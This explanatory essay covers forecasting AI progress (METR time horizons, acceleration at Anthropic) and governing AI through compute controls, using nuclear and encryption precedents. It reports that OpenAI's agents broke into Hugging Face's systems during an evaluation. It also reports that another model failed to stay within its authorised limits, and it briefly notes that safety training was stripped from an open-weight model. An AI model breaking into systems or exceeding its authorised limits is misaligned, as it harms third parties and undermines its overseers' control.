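Cost trends do not show when a technology will change the economy. The atomic bomb had its effect almost at once, when the United States used one in war three weeks after the first test, but electric power took about 40 years. The economic historian Paul David studied the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), because economists were then puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

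Companies opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and the large rise in manufacturing productivity came in the next decade.

David argued that factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their steam engines still worked, and so did the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, so scrapping them early was rarely profitable. Electricity also had to become cheaper. The largest savings came from rebuilding factories so that each machine had its own motor. Owners could then use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and repair one without stopping the rest. Architects and engineers took years to learn how to design such plants.

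A forecaster who knew only when inventors had made the first practical motors could not have worked out the date of the productivity boom. The price of power, the age of existing factories and the number of trained engineers would have been better evidence. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, as David's comparison suggested it might, but he had no formula for the year. The lag also varies widely between technologies. Penicillin went from its first patient to mass production in about four years, partly because doctors could use it without rebuilding their hospitals. Some researchers regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to appear, for reasons like David's. A forecast of what AI systems can do therefore leaves most of the uncertainty about their economic effects unresolved.

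### Trends in AI

AI researchers do not have a measure as simple as the price of a solar panel. The best-known substitute is the 50 percent time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

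The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are closer to four months. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64. The record also covers only about seven years. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, misjudging the trend causes as much error as new shocks do when a forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back.

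The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, has called the METR measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable systems, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But equal steps on the graph may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models would seem to speed up as they passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if the underlying progress were constant.

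METR also ran out of long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated set of evaluations that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and others that call for judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

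Developers can train a model by trial and reward when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of coding and mathematics. This is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A forecaster who extends the trend in checkable tasks has to assume that progress will carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many tests. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But the scale has no natural unit, and nobody knows how many points separate today's models from one that could run a laboratory. The index is therefore better for comparing rates of progress than for predicting when a given ability will arrive.

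### Models the public cannot see

The apparent trend changed in November 2026, after METR staff had a rare chance to see a frontier developer's internal data and interview its employees during 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The METR staff would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

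The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October. Anyone using only released models would have missed some of the most recent progress.

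METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If that guess is right, extrapolation has a more fundamental problem than missing data, because Wright's law and Moore's law both assume a steady relationship, and AI would be changing its own rate of progress.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave increases of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model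 made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. In 1939, Szilard made a similar case for withholding nuclear research.

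Public statements can also hide how unsure a developer is. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the report was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher.

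### Pauses, shelved releases and state programmes

A few companies can change the trend by deciding to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

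A short pause barely affects a long-term trend. If time horizons double every four months, two weeks without any progress would leave them about 8 percent below the trend, well within measurement error. A year-long pause would leave them at an eighth of the expected level. When a company shelves a release, however, it still has the model, which may help its researchers. Public charts would then show a slowdown that had not happened inside the company.

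A state programme could instead speed up the trend. Berg and Ho estimated that a national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would bring forward the growth of training compute by about two years. Forecasters could not tell from a curve fitted to past models whether a government will start one. If the government kept the project secret, outsiders would have to infer it from purchases of chips and electricity, and they could misread those clues as badly as the CIA misread the calcium from Bitterfeld.

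### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Some forecasters therefore ask when an ability would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed development. McCandlish, for example, wrote that METR thought progress could "by default" accelerate further. Such a forecast keeps the technical question apart from the political one, and readers can combine the two themselves:

*P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) · P(arrival if none) + P(slowdown) · P(arrival despite one)*

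Suppose a forecaster thinks an ability has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2029 without a slowdown and a 20 percent chance with one. If a slowdown has a 30 percent chance, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48 percent. Another forecaster might agree about the technology but think a slowdown much more likely, and so get a lower figure. If each gave only a single unconditional date, readers couldn't tell that the two disagreed about the slowdown rather than the technology.

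The condition also accounts for the way a forecast about a dangerous technology can change the outcome. If a prediction of rapid progress alarms companies or governments enough to make them stop, it will turn out wrong even though its technical reasoning was sound. But a forecaster has to say in advance what counts as a slowdown. OpenAI's two-week pause was deliberate, yet a forecaster who counted such a short pause as a slowdown would have an excuse for almost any error.

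In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the METR findings as a sign of rapid progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), though he noted that developers could still choose to stop. He also criticised people who were surprised by the acceleration, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

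The writer Ramez Naam disputes the measures themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compared forecasts based on METR's graph with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that the tasks AI could complete in real work were far shorter than forecast. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly than forecast. He argues that benchmark designers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. His data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI and may try harder ones as the models improve.

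For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of experts and a group of people with strong forecasting records. Both groups answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

| Source | Forecast or claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| thezvi | Full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away | Simple extrapolation of the speed-up at Anthropic |
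| METR | No evidence of major bottlenecks to further progress in the next 12 months | Internal data, with low confidence |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | The company's own target |
| Naam | AI in real work is far behind the influential forecasts, and the gap is growing | Use of AI inside OpenAI and Google |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among top forecasters, if it arrives before 2100 | Survey in April and May 2026 |

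These forecasts conflict less than they appear to because they concern different events. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated AI researcher would need to master only one occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

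The main disagreement is over whether gains on checkable tasks will soon extend to messy ones. If they do, results from real work should begin to catch up with benchmark results. Naam had to rely mostly on OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published comparable detail. Outsiders therefore cannot yet compare benchmark results with real work at Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration.

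## How can a technology with few developers or a scarce input be governed?

A government can control a concentrated technology through an input that every developer needs or through the few organisations that develop it. Nuclear governance relies mainly on controlling an input, fissile material. By 1945 the ideas behind the bomb had spread too widely to suppress, but the material was still very hard to make. Supporters of similar controls on AI see advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material. AI also has few frontier developers, and in 2026 governments and the companies themselves began trying to use that concentration to govern the technology.

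### Why governments could control bomb material

In the 1940s, a state could get enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb only by building very large plants. The material was therefore a much bigger obstacle than the knowledge, although many Americans thought after Hiroshima that they could stop other countries from building a bomb by guarding a single "atomic secret".

Mined uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. Inspectors can measure the percentage, weigh the material and seal the container. Uranium and plutonium are also radioactive, so instruments can identify them, and inspectors can test dust from a plant's walls to learn what the plant has been producing.

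By the time a plant has enriched natural uranium to 4 percent uranium-235, for reactor fuel, it has done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, for a bomb. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. A plant that leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste needs about 193 units to make a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent, and about 128 of those go into reaching 4 percent. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel could therefore go on to make bomb material fairly quickly.

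### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study international control of atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote most of its report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mines and refineries and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state could gain much by seizing those on its territory.

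States could keep their power stations and run them on "denatured" fuel, which the authority had mixed with another isotope to make it useless for weapons. According to the report itself, a state could remove the isotope with a large technical effort, and other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical. Denaturing never became a reliable safeguard, so the plan lacked the clear separation of civil from military material that it needed.

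President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and made several changes to the proposal. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan a few days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | International authority owns them | Private companies can mine and refine, and the authority runs the dangerous plants | States keep them |
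| American bombs | United States gives up control in stages | United States gives up control in stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | Early warning, with no set punishment | Swift punishment, with no Security Council veto | Punishment under each state's own law, with the veto kept |

In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

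Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, had pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supply. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. He also spent much of his effort on abolishing the veto, which Acheson and others thought hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious response would be war, whatever the Security Council's rules.

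Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan failed for several separate reasons, any of which might have been enough on its own. Better diplomacy would therefore probably not have saved it. American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb as a defence against the larger Soviet army. Stalin was determined to build his own bomb and would not allow foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet weaknesses. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

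There is less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones. Part of it is Gromyko's statement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. But Soviet scientists' continued work on a bomb throughout the talks supports that statement.

### Declaration, accounting and inspection

States accepted a much weaker system two decades later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate disarmament. Countries keep their own nuclear material and plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks how they use them. These checks are called safeguards.

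A state begins by declaring what nuclear material it has and how much. The IAEA then verifies that the declaration is correct and complete, as the Arms Control Association describes. After that, each plant keeps accounts much as a bank does. At regular intervals its staff measure what is there and compare the result with the records:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

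Because no measurement is exact, the measured stock of nuclear material rarely matches the records. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs. Accounting alone cannot rule out theft at such a plant, so inspectors also use cameras, seals, surprise visits and dust samples.

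Inspectors also need to detect missing material quickly, before a state can make a bomb from it. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a July letter that it aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June, when Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. By November, according to the agency's director general, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but did not have full access. They had not verified the uranium for five months. Safeguards depend on states admitting inspectors, because the IAEA cannot force its way in.

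### Hidden programmes and the Khan network

Early safeguards focused on what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to those they had been visiting. According to NTI, the system's weakness was also exposed by South Africa's announcement that it had secretly built and dismantled bombs, and by North Korea's incomplete declarations. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, under which a state declares much more about its nuclear industry and gives inspectors broader rights of access.

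The protocol is voluntary. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan avoided the system by trading in equipment. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, used them to make material for its bombs. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered parts from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia and Turkey, and shipped many of them through Dubai. Each part could look like ordinary industrial machinery, and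 inspectors had no nuclear material to weigh.

In October 2003, American and British intelligence arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted and searched. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan, whose network had supplied the parts, confessed on television two months later. The network had been trading for more than a decade before intelligence agencies exposed it. But Libya had not come close to building a weapon, although it had bought centrifuges and a bomb design. It lacked the engineers to make the equipment work, so fissile material was still hard to obtain.

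Nine states have nuclear weapons, compared with the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared there might be by the 1970s. Safeguards partly explain the lower number, but many countries that could have built a bomb also relied on American protection or decided that a bomb was not worth building.

### Computing power as a chokepoint

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case for governing AI through compute. They argue that it has four properties that data, algorithms and talent lack:

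- It is detectable, because large training runs need big buildings and a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable, because whoever owns a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and look up their speed.
- Its supply is concentrated in very few companies.

By their figures, an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 990 trillion operations per second, and they assume that developers achieve about 30 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 94 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 43,000 chips, which would draw some 55 megawatts before cooling and be hard to hide. The controls would also leave most computing unaffected, since data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022.

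Governments could use compute to govern AI in three ways. They could monitor development by requiring cloud companies to report large customers or by keeping a register of chips. They could direct compute towards uses they favour. They could also enforce rules by denying compute to developers who break them. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures are desirable, and they warn that such powers could expose trade secrets, invade privacy and give a government too much control over a widely needed resource.

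Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in that some steps in making them have only one manufacturer, while each type of equipment on the international nuclear control lists has between 6 and 59. But chips emit no radiation, so customs officers cannot detect them the way they detect plutonium.

A trained model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Someone with a bomb design still needs the material, as Libya found, whereas a model's weights are the finished product and can run on far fewer chips than it took to train them. Controls on compute therefore work only until someone releases or steals the weights. In one experiment that Sastry and colleagues cite, researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with $200 and a single chip.

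### Export controls on chips

The United States has used the chokepoint mainly against China. In October 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed slower versions that complied, and the government banned those a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of them, the H800. Other Chinese buyers smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Sastry and colleagues add that the controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually weaken American influence over it.

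The controls have since become less strict and less predictable. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped a planned worldwide licensing system, blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, with limits on quantity, but still barred sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H200. In August 2026 Nvidia still included no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026).

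An American official can change the supply of chips to China within months, which no one could do with uranium once lower-grade ore proved usable. But the same power lets a government trade away export controls for money or diplomatic favours.

### Laws with compute and revenue thresholds

Some governments have used compute to decide which developers a law covers. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

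California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It places heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The revenue test protects small companies and is simple to apply, but a well-funded start-up with no product to sell yet would escape the heavier duties.

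### The falling compute needed for a given ability

The main objection to compute thresholds is that better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is:

*C(t) = C(0) / r^t*

The table applies this to a model that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip counts are for a 90-day run on H100s, as before.

| Years later | If the need falls threefold a year | H100s | If it falls sixfold a year | H100s |
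|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 10²⁶ | 43,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 14,400 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7,200 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 200 |

The slower rate is close to what Ho and colleagues measured for language models up to 2023. Anson Ho's later best guess was tenfold a year, which would bring the figure down to 10²³ after three years. A government can find 43,000 chips fairly easily, but 200 would be harder to find because they would fit in a few rooms of an ordinary office building.

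The cost of matching a model falls even faster than the compute needed, because chips also improve. At the rental price of $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues use, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $520 million. If chip performance per dollar rises 30 percent a year, a developer could match the resulting model three years later for about $9 million at the threefold rate, or $1.1 million at the sixfold rate.

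DeepSeek-V3 shows this happening. It uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

That is about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. V3 still scored higher than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. V3's training compute is also below the EU's threshold, although the European Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds.

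Sastry and colleagues reply that a threshold is meant to catch the most capable models of the day, regardless of what those models can do. Frontier developers use the same improved methods as others and also buy more compute. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, as it has for notable models, a frontier training run would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 7 × 10²⁷ in three years. It would still be far above the threshold, but so would many less advanced models, so regulators may need to raise the threshold to avoid covering much of the industry.

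The reply works well for dangers that come from having the best model, such as a military advantage, but less well for a danger that appears at a fixed level of ability. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, that help is just as dangerous three years later, when hundreds of developers can provide it. In such cases, controls on compute delay the spread of the ability. Regulators see it first in a few large companies and can use the delay to improve defences such as vaccines and software security.

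Regulators may not get even that warning from specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed earlier methods with less than 10²³ FLOP. The reply also depends on the best models continuing to need much more training compute than others, but AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Regulators who rely on compute alone could miss an important model, so it makes sense for the EU to treat its threshold as a presumption and for California to review its definitions every year.

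### Agreements among frontier developers

Governments can also deal directly with the few companies at the frontier. In 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar call in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bring in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

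METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed that an evaluator with that kind of access can learn a lot, but also that the company can decide how much of what the evaluator learns becomes public. An evaluator who works by invitation has only the rights the company agrees to, whereas an IAEA inspector has rights under a treaty.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Within a week, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026). The accord improves oversight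 but doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 followed incidents with its own models and did not depend on rivals pausing too.

A pact to slow down is more plausible when there are few developers. If each member has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word for a year, and the members act independently, a pact among 4 companies has an 81 percent chance of lasting the year, and a pact among 20 has a 36 percent chance. In reality, one company's defection gives the others a reason to follow. Rivals that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law unless the government approves.

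Developers outside the pact limit how long it can last. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies might catch up after about seven months, which is Epoch AI's estimate of their average lag. They would probably need longer, since they would have no new American models to learn from, and export controls could slow them further. The two methods of control therefore support each other, because the leading companies lose less of their lead by waiting when chips are restricted.

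Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, answer the employees' letter with a more limited plan. They would first decide how much automation of AI research would be dangerous. If companies passed that point, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing models. They are unsure whether this would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend only preparing for it. They want better technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other, and laws that make companies disclose more about the models they use internally. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

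### What researchers take from the nuclear case

The 43 works in Hatz's review draw on nuclear history to discuss the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Few recommend copying a nuclear institution, but many borrow concepts from the history. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from rushing to build superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Other works use the plans of 1946 to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas, such as an international monopoly on a dangerous technology.

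Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. On that reading, China is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in an American lead, and Washington and Beijing would have to agree on what they both fear before they could reach a deal.

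Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology developed by private companies, that software changes quickly and is hard to inspect, and that governments do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. They most often criticize the idea of an "IAEA for AI". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 had similar doubts about such an agency, and it calls the analogy "informative and incomplete".

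Hatz defends the analogy despite these differences, but her selection of works favours it. She included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case and excluded any that made no recommendations for AI. She would probably have left out a work that found nothing useful in the nuclear case.

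## How can a widely spread technology be governed?

A government that cannot stop people from developing a technology can still regulate its uses, make sellers check their customers and prepare the public for misuse. The histories of encryption and genetic engineering show what can go right and wrong. The US government tried to slow the spread of encryption by restricting exports, and biologists agreed among themselves to pause some genetic engineering experiments.

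### Four precedents

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation report, compared four technologies that influential people had already proposed as models for AI.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
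| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that a government can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A serious risk gives governments a reason to impose strict rules, but those rules do more harm when the technology also has valuable civilian uses. High barriers to development keep the number of developers small, and inspectors can count physical materials such as uranium.

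Some of the answers depend on dates and definitions. The internet posed few obvious dangers when engineers designed it, but criminals now use it to attack hospitals. Vermeer's "no" for military uses of genetic engineering refers to policy around 1975 and excludes biological weapons, which he treats separately.

Vermeer's advice for AI depends on how dangerous it turns out to be and how hard it is to build. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear system could suit it. If the risks are small, he prefers the internet's model, in which the state paid for early research and then left technical standards to engineers. Governments lose some power under this model. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of those standards, once refused an American request to change them to help with lawful wiretaps.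 If AI is dangerous but easy to build, he recommends something like the early rules for genetic engineering and warns against repeating the policy on encryption.

Nuclear-style governance might work while a dangerous AI ability is new but fail later, because the compute needed to reproduce that ability keeps falling.

### Export controls on encryption

The US government had strong encryption almost to itself until the 1970s. After Diffie and Hellman published their work on public-key cryptography, officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared such methods would spread abroad. According to Vermeer, NSA officials tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. An NSA employee also warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group might break export law. The National Academies' *Cryptography's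 Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the talk went ahead after Stanford consulted its lawyers. In 1979 the agency tried persuasion instead, and academics came to accept limited national security reviews of their work.

Companies faced stricter controls. The law classed encryption as a munition, and a 1992 agreement made export easy only for software with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long an attacker would need to find a key at that speed.

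| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

Banks, hospitals and online shops needed keys that a criminal could not break in seconds. Officials offered to allow stronger encryption if a third party kept a copy of each key for the police, but few customers wanted that. Foreign companies were also free to sell better products. In *International Cryptography* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls that the administration first claimed no such products existed. After studies found hundreds of them, it argued that they were no good.

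Software was also difficult to control. Federal prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann after his encryption program PGP spread abroad, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters then exported the program's source code as printed books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code could count as protected speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case.

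The U.S. government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put commercial encryption under the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. Two years later, the bureau's *Export licensing* (1998) allowed exports of encryption with keys of any length to banks in certain countries. The largest change came in January 2000, when the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption of any strength to companies and individuals abroad. Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) reports that the computer industry saw this as a victory. The government did not reverse the change after the attacks of September 2001.

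Vermeer concludes that the export controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users could still get it. The controls also cost American companies sales and weakened security at home. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick some web browsers into using them. A few more years of weak encryption may have been valuable to an agency that wanted to read as much foreign traffic as possible, but the policy was much less useful for keeping strong encryption from terrorists or foreign spies.

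### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put off the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses.

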